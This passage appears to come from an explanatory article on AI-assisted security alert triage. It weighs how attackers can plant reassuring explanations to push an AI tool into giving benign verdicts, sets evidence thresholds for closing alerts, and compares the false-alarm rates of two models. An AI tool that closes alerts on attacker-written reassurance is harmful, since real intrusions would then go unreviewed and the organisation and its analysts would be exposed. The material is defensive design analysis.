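Suppose that a review takes 15 minutes and always finds the attack, while a missed attack takes 40 hours to repair. Closing an alert without review then saves time on average only if p is below 0.25 / 40, or about 0.6%. In the first column of the table, the average closed alert has a 0.58% chance of being an attack, just under the limit. With manipulation, the chance is 4.8%, about eight times the limit. The chance was 5% before the tool gave any verdict, so a benign verdict barely lowers it when there is manipulation.

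A reassuring explanation needs stronger support than a warning because nobody may look at the alert again if the team acts on a mistaken all-clear. A team that acts on a mistaken warning loses 15 minutes, and the reviewer can correct the error. Attackers also usually have more to gain from planting reassurance, although some try to create false alarms to keep analysts busy.

The following rules apply this reasoning to common decisions:

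| Decision | Support it needs |
|---|---|
| Choosing which evidence to open first | The explanation is enough |
| Sending an alert to an analyst | A specific reason for concern is enough, even if unverified |
| Closing an alert | A record the attacker could not write must account for the suspicious activity |
| Trusting a program or sender in future | The same kind of record, plus a person's approval |
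| Disconnecting a computer or blocking a supplier | Independent evidence of harm, unless waiting would be more dangerous |
| Calling a number given in an explanation | The same number must appear in the company's own records |

A valid signature alone would not justify closing the importer's alert, because it would not explain the new destination address. A search that found nothing would not be enough either. A change record showing that the backup manager had approved the address would justify closing the alert, provided the intruder could not have edited the record.

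Some existing tools follow parts of these rules. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, the code-checking tool Codex Security treats text in the code as data and drops a finding only on evidence from the source. The assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* gathers evidence and drafts reports, while the analyst makes the final decision. This helps only if the analyst looks beyond the draft. The researchers first used the assistant themselves and introduced it to colleagues once they felt comfortable relying on its output to close cases.

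Escalating every alert would stop the tool from wrongly closing any, but reviewing 1,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, and tired analysts might then mistakenly close alerts about real attacks. Even a moderate bias towards escalation adds many hours of work. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-4o-mini correctly identified only 32 of 50 false alarms in one collection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 46 and caught every real attack. At those rates, the importer's 950 harmless alerts would produce 342 unnecessary reviews (about 86 hours) with the first model and 76 (19 hours) with the second.

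Automatic verification could keep analysts' workload between these extremes. Suppose that, under manipulation, the tool calls 855 harmless alerts and 43 attacks benign, and trustworthy records explain 700 of the harmless alerts but none of the attacks. The tool closes those 700 and escalates the other 198, along with the 102 alerts it already escalates. Analysts then review 300 alerts in 75 hours instead of 102 in about 26, and all 50 attacks reach them. If the records explained fewer harmless alerts, analysts would have more to review. The company could reduce that workload by keeping better records of approved software, destinations and maintenance, rather than by accepting weaker evidence for closing alerts.
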